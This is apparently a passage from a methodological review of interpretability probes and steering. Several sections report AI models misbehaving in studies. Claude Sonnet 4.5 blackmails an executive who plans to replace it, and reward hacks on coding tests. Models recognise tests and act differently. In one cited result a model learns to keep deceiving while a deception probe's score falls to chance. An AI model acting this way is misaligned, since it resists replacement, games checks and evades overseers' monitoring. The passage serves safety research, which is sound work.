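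Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model older than today's transformers. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog" might get the tag for adverbs and would keep it in every sentence. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

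selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it could also memorise nearly any set of tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo had computed.

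Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). They may be more accurate only because the word itself is easier to recognise in the first layer.

A control task is different from shuffling the labels of individual examples. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a large MLP should score at chance on new data, and a higher score suggests a leak or a lucky selection. In a control task, each word gets a random tag, which the probe can memorise and apply to the same word in the test set. For a probe that reads one activation per prompt, the task needs something other than words that recurs in both the training and test sets, such as topics. A researcher could give each topic a random label and see how well the probe learns it.

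*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks, pointing out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a random model instead of the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Control tasks are still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a check on probes. They work best for comparing two probes on the same activations.

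Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, came across the problem in an arithmetic experiment. They trained four-layer transformers to add three-digit numbers and write the result in reverse, units digit first. Some models wrote one digit per token, so at the "=" sign they had to predict only the units digit. Linear probes at that position decoded the units digit, but their accuracy on the tens and hundreds digits stayed near chance in every layer.

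In the models that read whole numbers and wrote single digits, an MLP probe with 64 hidden units predicted the tens and hundreds digits better than chance in the two middle layers. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the probe was partly doing the addition itself, because the linear probe showed no such pattern and the effect was gone by the last layer.

That is plausible but not certain, because the model could have represented the digits non-linearly in the middle layers and dropped them later. The MLP probe also beat the linear probe on the units digit in the models that read and wrote whole numbers as single tokens, and Baeumel and colleagues took that gap as a sign of a non-linear representation. They had good reason to treat the two cases differently, because a model that writes the whole result at once needs the units digit at the "=" sign, while a model that writes digit by digit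 doesn't need the tens digit yet.

The accuracy gap between an MLP and a linear probe therefore can't show on its own whether the model or the probe computes the value. Another test is to train the same MLP to predict something the model doesn't need to compute, such as the tens digit of the difference between the two numbers. Similar accuracy would suggest that the MLP computes the values itself instead of reading them from the residual stream.

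### Text-only baselines and matched pairs

A text-only baseline is a simple classifier trained on the same texts without access to the model. A common one counts the words in each text, gives more weight to words that few texts contain (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression. An even simpler one uses only the text's length. If either does as well as the probe, the probe may be detecting only words or length.

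The baseline needs access to everything that could have influenced the activation. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar used a system prompt to instruct the models to answer factual questions either honestly or with deliberate falsehoods, and the probes used the activation at the last token of the reply. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998, while a TF-IDF baseline scored between 0.48 and 0.56, roughly chance.

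This is weaker evidence than it looks that the probes read something deeper than wording, because they might simply have detected which instruction the model had received. The last token can attend to the system prompt, which contained the instruction. The baseline's input presumably left out the system prompt, because the two instructions would have revealed the label.

Kumar's data allow a more direct test. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. A probe for lying should do worse on those examples. In the 27B model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 for examples in which the model lied and 0.998 for those in which it didn't. As Kumar notes, the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive or just features of the prompt.

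Matched pairs, like the messages about a safe and a dangerous dose of Tylenol, prevent a probe from separating the classes by length, topic or format. But the texts in each pair must still differ in some way, and the probe may respond to that particular wording instead of the concept.

### Evaluation awareness or the format of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers often look for this ability by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. These differ in format as well as purpose, because benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates, such as a question with four lettered options.

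*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a crossed design, testing every combination of purpose and format to separate the two. An AI model rewrote real user messages as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning dataset were used as conversational test prompts. The probes read activations at the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of prompts they classified as evaluation at layer 24.

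| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary use, conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual contrast uses only the first and third groups, so format predicts the label perfectly. A probe trained on this contrast classified all four groups by format and therefore got purpose wrong whenever format and purpose disagreed.

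Devbunova ruled out some other explanations. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for user messages, so she sampled user messages to match the benchmark's length distribution. Rewriting user messages in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect. Some rewritten questions in the control data had accidentally included answers, which hid part of the format effect. Before she removed them, the probe flagged only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites.

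Training on all four groups reduced the error on rewritten user messages to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that this probe learned the difference in purpose, but it may have learned to recognise where the text came from. All the ordinary-use prompts, in both formats, came from one collection of user chats, and none of the test prompts did. The opening line of a dialogue also gives little sign that it belongs to a test, so 100% accuracy on those lines is suspicious. The same probe classified none of the 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation, although all of them are test prompts. Testing the probe on a source left out of training would show whether it works on collections it was not trained on.

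Matched pairs don't fully solve the problem if the test data are confounded. Heidari and colleagues built their evaluation direction from matched pairs, but they tested whether it separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark, so differences in format could have contributed to the AUROC of over 0.7. Their comparison with random directions shows that not just any direction would separate the two collections, but a direction for format would pass that test too.

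The wording of the pairs also affects a probe's results. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) combined each of several ways of announcing a test with each of several ways of announcing ordinary use, keeping the task text identical. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size, and changing the wording alone could reproduce either result. The ranking of the models changes with the wording, so averaging over many wordings can fix this problem but adding more test questions can't.

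Format may be a real cue that models use, as well as a confound. Singh and Chaudhary asked small models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons in models below 5 billion parameters, and about 60% near 12 billion. Stated reasons may not match what happens inside a model, but if they do, a probe that detects format in a small model is detecting much of what that model uses to judge whether a prompt is a test.

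### New data: emotions and cyberattacks

Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion that is relevant at the current token. The team also looked for a probe that would show a speaker's emotional state throughout a conversation, even when the speaker was talking about something else. They generated five kinds of dialogue, each with a preamble describing a character's emotion, and trained one logistic regression on all five kinds to distinguish 15 emotions. They held out a tenth of the data, on which guessing would give an accuracy of 0.067.

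| Emotion in the dialogue | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed naturally | 0.713 |
| Hidden | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Unexpressed, writing a story | 0.760 |
| Unexpressed, discussing other people | 0.826 |

Every score is far above chance. Oddly, the probe scored higher when characters discussed other people than when they expressed their own emotion.

The team then ran the probe over a large collection of natural documents and read the passages that activated it most. These passages had little recognisable emotional content, and even their activations were very low. The original emotion vectors had passed the same test because their top passages matched their emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the mixed probe had probably overfitted to its training data, and they did not use it as evidence of a lasting emotional state. One possible explanation is that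 attention carried traces of the description in the preamble into the later tokens. Natural documents rarely begin with such a description.

Reading the passages that the probe scores highest takes about an hour, needs no labels, and can reveal a failure that a test set from the same source as the training data would miss.

The probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini failed at very different rates under different conditions. In very long prompts, the linear mean probe missed 99% of the attacks and the attention probe missed 88% (see the section on probes). Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data reduced the share it missed to about 1%. The table shows the share of attacks missed under other changes.

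| Classifier | Short attacks | Attacks over several turns | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.58% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

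The attention probe did well on known jailbreaks (ways of altering a request to get past a model's safeguards) without having trained on any, but it missed over a third of the attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. Training on long prompts nearly solved the problem of length but helped only somewhat with the other changes. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on different kinds of data from those they tested on. For example, none of the harmless short prompts in their validation set involved coding, while all of those in the test set did. Testing this way gives a more realistic estimate of error than a random split, and separate error rates for each kind of change are more informative than one average.

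### Deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, published some of the best-known deception probes. They trained the probes on the activations of models instructed to be honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how they then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived spontaneously, such as one about insider trading. Testing on different situations is more demanding than testing on held-out examples of the training task. Kumar cites an AUROC of 0.999 for the probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

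Later tests found less generalisation. Kumar used three kinds of deception, namely false answers on instruction, deception while role-playing, and statements that contradict what the model appears to believe. These are the AUROCs for the 27B model:

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
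| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Kumar infers that large models represent the three kinds in separate regions of activation space. But an AUROC of 0.15 is far from chance, since reversing the probe's scores would give 0.85. The probe may have picked up a feature, such as reply style, that correlates with deception in one dataset and with honesty in the other. Random directions can also score far from 0.5 when two classes differ strongly, so comparing the probe with many of them would help.

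A low score for the top principal component doesn't rule out a single direction that represents deception, because that component is the direction of greatest variance, which needn't be the one that best separates the classes. Kumar also rejects the idea that a single direction can represent deception, because the top principal component gave an AUROC of only 0.61–0.80. But a linear probe's score also depends on a single direction, and those scores reached at least 0.998 within a dataset.

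Failures caused by changes of style were easier to fix. When the 27B model answered in styles such as pirate talk or sarcasm, the probe's performance fell to about chance. After training on four styles, the probe averaged 0.983 on four others. The original training data had been too narrow. But the labels still came from instructions to be honest or deceptive, so the repaired probe may also be detecting the instruction.

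Other results suggest that different kinds of deception may need separate probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), scores from probes for different types often correlated weakly or negatively in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Probes can also fail under deliberate attack. Kumar cites work in which adding text to the prompt cut the share of deception caught to nearly zero. In other work he cites, a model learned through reinforcement learning to keep deceiving while the probe's score fell to chance. This second result applies to the probe used as a penalty in training, and a new probe might still have found the deception.

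The labels themselves may also be unreliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning attempts to create a false belief to achieve some goal. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned an automatic response, with no aim to deceive. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a character, and the paper counts Apollo's tests among those that use such scenarios. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so that it believes the false statement it makes.

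Smith and colleagues propose changing the scenario to test whether the behaviour depends on what the model thinks the other party believes. If the model keeps telling the same lie when the scenario makes clear that the other party already knows the truth, the lie is more likely to be a reflex than a strategy. Until datasets have labels that distinguish the two, a high AUROC shows that a probe separates the examples in a dataset, but it's unclear whether the probe would detect the kind of deception that safety researchers worry about most.

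### What a null result means

If a probe scores at chance, the information may be absent, or the probe may have been applied in the wrong place or may assume the wrong kind of pattern. Baeumel and colleagues tried circular probes, which assume that the ten digits lie around a circle in activation space. These probes failed on the models that both read and wrote whole numbers as single tokens, even though those models got 85% of the sums right. The digits had to be in the activations, but they probably weren't arranged in a circle.

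A probe can also read the wrong token. In Nemotron-49B, the evaluation direction worked in the middle layers only when the team averaged over all tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a model may leave information about a lasting emotional state at earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention only when needed. A probe at the current token would then usually find nothing.

A small test set can also hide a real effect. A probe that is right 60% of the time in the long run will score 50% or lower on about one in eight test sets of 40 items.

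A null result is more convincing with a positive control, a case where the same kind of probe does find the information. Baeumel and colleagues provided one for the missing tens digits by retraining their models to write results in the normal order, where the first digit can depend on a carry from the second. Linear probes at the last layer could then partly decode the second digit before the model wrote it. Accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.29 in models that read single digits and from 0.12 to 0.69 in those that read whole numbers, with chance at 0.10. The probes could therefore find a later digit when it was useful for computing the first. Baeumel and colleagues still claim only that the digits were not decodable in the original models, not that they were absent.

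### Rare events and false alarms

As the earlier example of rare cyberattack requests showed, even a probe that detects the right thing can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Out of 100,000 replies, we should expect:

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
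| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or about 9%. The probe's accuracy is 99.0%, yet a probe that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.9%. In general, if a fraction p of cases are real, and the probe flags a fraction r of the real cases and f of the others,

share of alarms that are right = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common deceptive replies are. An AUROC of 0.999 means that an honest reply outscores a deceptive one in one out of 1,000 pairs. This could happen if 1% of honest replies scored higher than the lowest-scoring 10% of deceptive ones. A threshold low enough to catch every deceptive reply would then flag that 1% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, this gives about ten false alarms for each real case.

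In the first example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095% for half the alarms to be right. Showing that a probe's rate is this low takes a lot of data. If the probe raises no false alarms on 3,000 honest replies, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is still about 0.1%. Those replies also have to resemble the ones the probe will be used on.

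A second check can remove many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds and sent the prompts that scored between them to a Gemini model. Gemini checked fewer than 10% of prompts, and the combination missed fewer attacks than Gemini did alone, although the uncertainty was large for most of the settings they compared. In the deception example, if a second classifier confirmed 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 50 false ones would remain. 63% of the remaining alarms would then be right. The gain depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes, but they may well share some, such as flagging honest replies that are written like typical lies.

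## What activations can and cannot tell about behaviour

If a probe has passed the checks in the previous section, it detects the property named in its label. A researcher might then make any of four claims about the model, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The information is decodable | The probe predicts the label on new data, and text-only baselines and matched inputs rule out simpler cues |
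| The model uses it | Removing the information, or swapping in its value from another prompt, changes the output more than an equally large change to something else |
| Changing it changes the output | Steering shifts the output as expected, comparison vectors don't, and the text stays fluent |
| It explains the behaviour in ordinary use | Natural differences in the activation predict when the behaviour occurs and are large enough to produce it, and other causes don't account for it as well |

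Either the second or the third claim can be true when the other is false. A model may use information that a researcher can't easily change, because backup components restore it. Steering may also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

The fourth claim is the hardest to support. Suppose that adding 5 units of a vector raises a model's cheating rate from 20% to 70%, an average of 10 percentage points per unit. If the activation varies by only 0.5 units in ordinary use, that would change the rate by about 5 points. The vector would be good for controlling the model but would explain little of its cheating in ordinary use.

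An explanation must also be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this requirement in their definition of the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and they also require explanations to be causal. "The model cheated because of its desperation vector" should therefore lead to a prediction that could turn out false, such as that the model will cheat less when a researcher holds the vector at its average value.

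### Information that the model doesn't act on

A model can encode information in its activations without acting on it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 960 investment prompts, each offering 20,000 dollars in 6 months or a larger sum in 10 years. Many prompts also stated a deadline. The activations formed clusters ordered by deadline, from seconds to centuries. Yet when the deadline was one to five years away, so that only the 6-month option could pay out in time, the model chose the 10-year option in 47–53% of cases.

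The team found that the model's choice depended on the order of the options, so a rate near 50% does not necessarily mean it was guessing. A model that always picks the first option will be right half the time if the order is balanced, however confident it is on each prompt. The size of the reward made almost no difference. Of the 29 other models tested, only frontier models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 chose the feasible option in 95–100% of cases.

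The probe accuracy of 99.2% reported earlier came from different texts, so it doesn't measure how well a probe can read the deadline in the investment prompts. To choose correctly, the model also has to compare the deadline with both payment dates. It may represent the deadline without making the comparison, or make the comparison without using the result. A probe for "this option pays too late" could help distinguish these possibilities.

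*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures a similar gap on questions about cause and effect by subtracting the accuracy of the model's yes/no answers from the accuracy of a linear probe. It counts an answer as encoded only if the probe's answer flips when a minimal edit reverses the causal direction and control directions score at chance. When a probe passes these strict tests of decodability and is right where the model's answer is wrong, the decodable information didn't determine the model's answer.

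### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a test of whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect. They trained a linear probe for the property, projected out the directions it relied on, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether the model's predictions got worse.

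They applied the test to the last layer of BERT, an older transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. When the word itself was visible in the input, BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time. The table shows what happened after they removed grammatical and other properties, and after they instead removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
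|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but removing them did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT used that information. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions left only 30, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage.

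Even the result for phrase boundaries is limited, because the method removes only what a linear probe can find and BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than the random control did. Whether a model uses information at a given layer can therefore depend on the task.

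Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, ran a similar test on models trained with both images and text. They computed a direction as the mean representation of text minus that of images, and projected it out while the models answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, this lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points (69 of 250 questions) and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions produced as large a difference between the two kinds of task. LLaMA-7B, a comparable model without the image training, lost only about 2 points on the navigation task.

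Two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, use separate pathways to understand and generate images. Removing the direction from the generation pathway hurt spatial tasks more than logic tasks, by 16.8 points in BAGEL and 8.0 in Janus-Pro. A probe could also decode spatial information from the understanding pathway, but removing that pathway's direction did not selectively hurt spatial tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the decodable information in the understanding pathway does not drive spatial reasoning.

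That conclusion may be too strong. Removing the direction damaged the models broadly, because the direction overlapped with much else in the activations. The test therefore couldn't isolate the spatial information in this pathway, so it doesn't show whether the models use it.

Even when a model uses a concept, the probe's direction may be the wrong one to change. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe about a third of the way through the language model Minerva-7B detected false premises with 77% accuracy. Using the probe's direction failed to change the model's false answers, while directions from the Jacobian lens did much better. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the features of a sparse autoencoder with a truth probe. The features that best matched the probe's weights were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's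 answers. Taking into account how the features activated identified many more of those that did.

### Finding a fact and editing it

Patching can show where a model processes a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that location is a good guide to where to edit the fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly.

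To locate each fact, they patched the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLPs into a run with noise on the fact's subject, such as "Paris", and measured how far this restored the probability of the right answer. They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes one MLP's weights so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit as

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

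where p is the probability of the false answer.

A fact's location was a poor guide to where to edit it. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact being located there and the edit succeeding was −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the fact's location raised this to only 94.8%.

These figures are harder to interpret because ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the fact's location to explain. The location matters so little for this kind of edit because the residual stream is a sum, so a new association added at a different layer can outweigh the old one without replacing it. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble their patching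 test more closely, location predicted success somewhat, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) later suggested that a more specific kind of localisation can help. It distinguishes components that look up a fact from later ones that extract it for the answer. Standard patching methods favour the later components because they have a large direct effect on the output, but edits to the lookup components were more robust.

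*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections to fix failures of AI agents and compared training a few selected layers with ordinary fine-tuning. In the Qwen model, training only the selected layers changed 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It left a slightly higher burden of failures (0.225 against 0.205) but did less damage to the model's existing abilities. Results differed among the five model families, and the paper concludes that the benefits of localised editing are real but limited.

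Steering has the same problem. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics, where several layers write the sign along a shared direction. An intervention that missed some of those layers had little effect because the others compensated. Subtracting the direction worked in four models but had little effect in Phi, where the same layers partly amplified a sign instead of writing it.

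Testing weak steering first may be the best way to predict the effects of stronger steering. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that knowing where a model represented something added little to predictions of how well steering would work. The model's response to weak steering did predict the effects of stronger steering, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.83 on new facts in three models. A researcher who plans to steer at full strength can run this check first with a fraction of the compute.

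### Tool decisions before the reasoning starts

Activations can predict some decisions well before a model writes them down. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, such as a weather service, or answer without one. They used two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. At the last prompt token, before the model had written any reasoning, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

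The probe's AUROC dropped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. Its predictions before and after the reasoning matched in over 80% of cases. Two unrelated sets of predictions would agree about 51% of the time if both predicted a tool call in 57% of cases, which is roughly the share where When2Call requires one. So the early activation is informative, but the prediction still changed in up to a fifth of cases.

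The dip could mean that the models reconsidered the decision. It could also be an effect of token position, because an activation mid-sentence mostly serves to continue that sentence, and attention at later tokens can still retrieve the decision from the prompt.

Some of the early accuracy may come from detecting whether a suitable tool is available. In these benchmarks, some prompts come with a suitable tool and others with an unsuitable one or none, so a probe could use this difference to predict the model's choice even if the activations don't yet encode that choice. A text-only baseline would help test this explanation, as would testing the probe only on prompts where the model sometimes calls the tool and sometimes doesn't.

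To test for a causal effect, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a difference in means at the last prompt token and steered with it. They used 100 new prompts for each direction of change. The table shows how often the decision flipped at the highest steering strength.

| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling one | From not calling a tool to calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
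| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the team steered with a true/false direction from an unrelated task, where activations had a similar length. This flipped no decisions. The control is stronger than random noise, although it uses only one direction.

The flips show that the direction can change the decision. But the team added the vector throughout the prompt and the reply, so the activation before the reasoning may not have already determined the decision. With reasoning switched off, Qwen's flip rates on When2Call fell from 49% to 18% and from 62% to 29%. Reasoning gives the vector many more tokens to act on, which could explain the difference. Patching only the last prompt token would test more directly whether the decision was made before the reasoning.

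The steered reasoning often contained made-up justifications. When one user asked to hear "Baby Shark", the only available tool could set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play the song, but with steering it argued that the user must have wanted to set the volume, and set it to 100. Two language models judged the changes in reasoning and agreed on 58 cases in which steering made Qwen call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of them, the reasoning invented facts, settings or user wishes.

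Written reasoning can therefore give a fluent argument for a decision without mentioning what caused it. The researchers forced the decision here by steering, so the result doesn't show how often this happens without steering.

### Emotion vectors, blackmail and reward hacking

In their study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues applied steering to a more serious behaviour, blackmail. They put the model in a fictional company where it learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one recognised the test too often and never blackmailed the executive.

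They steered with the "desperate" and "calm" vectors at 5% of the typical activation length:

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Natural differences in activation showed the same pattern. Across six versions of the scenario, blackmail tended to be more common when the "desperate" vector was more active at the end of the prompt, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

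Steering with either the "happy" or the "sad" emotion vector reduced blackmail, so the effect of "desperate" doesn't come simply from making the model's state more negative. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail at low strength and reduced it at higher strength. In some of the high-strength runs, the model revealed the affair to the entire company, which did not count as blackmail, so the lower blackmail rate does not show that the model behaved better.

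The team also gave the model seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could say so or cheat ("reward hacking"), for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. Steering from low to high "calm" reduced the rate from about 65% to 10%. Both comparisons are between two steered extremes, so they overstate the change from normal behaviour.

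One of these tasks was to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. The unsteered model cheated 30% of the time. Moderate steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 100%, and steering away from it by the same amount lowered the rate to 0%. In the example that Sofroniew and colleagues published, the steered model's text showed no sign of desperation.

This is good evidence that changing the vectors changes the behaviour, and there is some evidence for the fourth claim too. In an unsteered run of the same task, the "desperate" vector became more active as the tests kept failing and less active once the cheat had worked. Showing that the vector explains the cheating would also require showing that its natural rise is large enough to cause it. A cheating rate of 0% after subtracting a fixed amount doesn't show this, because the subtraction can push the activation below its normal range.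 Holding the activation at its average level throughout the run would be a better test. If cheating stayed near 30%, something else would be causing most of it.

Steering can also replace one problem with another. Steering the model away from "loving" made it less likely to agree with users' false beliefs, but also made it harsher towards users. Measuring only agreement would not have revealed the harshness.

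### Unspoken awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences, to look for unspoken suspicions of being tested. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one test was a blackmail scenario. The model refused and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that it might be a test. But descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

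In 10 of 16 evaluations, Anthropic found that descriptions of the model's activations indicated awareness of a test more than 5% of the time. The model's own text rarely mentioned a test in most of the evaluations. A rate like 5% needs a comparison with ordinary conversations, because the descriptions often contain errors. The Decoder reports that they were right about general themes 64% of the time and about specific details, such as quotations, 24% of the time. Suspicion of a test is closer to a theme than to a specific detail, but checking the input text can't confirm it.

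The same audit produced a hypothesis that Anthropic could check. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired English prompts with replies in other languages. The training data did contain such examples.

The descriptions alone don't show that awareness of being tested changed what Opus 4.6 did. Steering gave evidence of such an effect in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model showed no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests, and researchers there suspected that it was recognising them as tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when they subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Interpreting this result also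 requires comparing it with the effects of other vectors.

### One activation and a long reply

An activation taken at the end of the prompt can reflect only what the model has computed by then. In a 36-layer model, that is at most 36 layers of computation in sequence. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input and goes through all the layers. A chain of reasoning can therefore involve more sequential steps than one pass allows, and the activation from the end of the prompt can't contain results that the model has yet to work out.

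The model usually samples each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Two replies to the same prompt can therefore differ in an early word and then follow different arguments, even though the activation at the end of the prompt is the same for both.

An agent takes many actions and sees their results, which add information from outside. Suppose that an agent's code fails a test half the time for reasons it can't foresee, and that the agent cheats after 80% of failures but never otherwise, so it cheats in 40% of runs. Before the run, even the best probe on the first prompt can do no better than always predict "no cheating", which is right 60% of the time. Once the test result is known, predicting cheating after a failure and no cheating after a pass is right 90% of the time.

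In a long coding session, Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "desperate" vector become more active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work left. Because such vectors mostly follow the current token, a low reading at one point predicts little about the next hundred tokens.

For an agent, it makes sense to record activations after each tool result and right before each action. If a reading is meant to give early warning, researchers should report how far ahead of the behaviour it was taken. If a probe detects cheating only while the model is writing the cheat, researchers can still use it to stop the action, but they learn little about what led to it.

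### Complete explanations or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much of a neural network they should try to explain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it announced that it now chooses problems by how much solving them could help make advanced AI safe. It judges its work by proxy tasks, which are concrete tests where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. It also advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing.

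The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 on them, judging progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, but later concluded that it had learned little from those scores about whether the features were useful. The prediction that probes built on such features would cope better with unfamiliar data mostly failed when the team tested it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) pointed to the Sonnet 4.5 case, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

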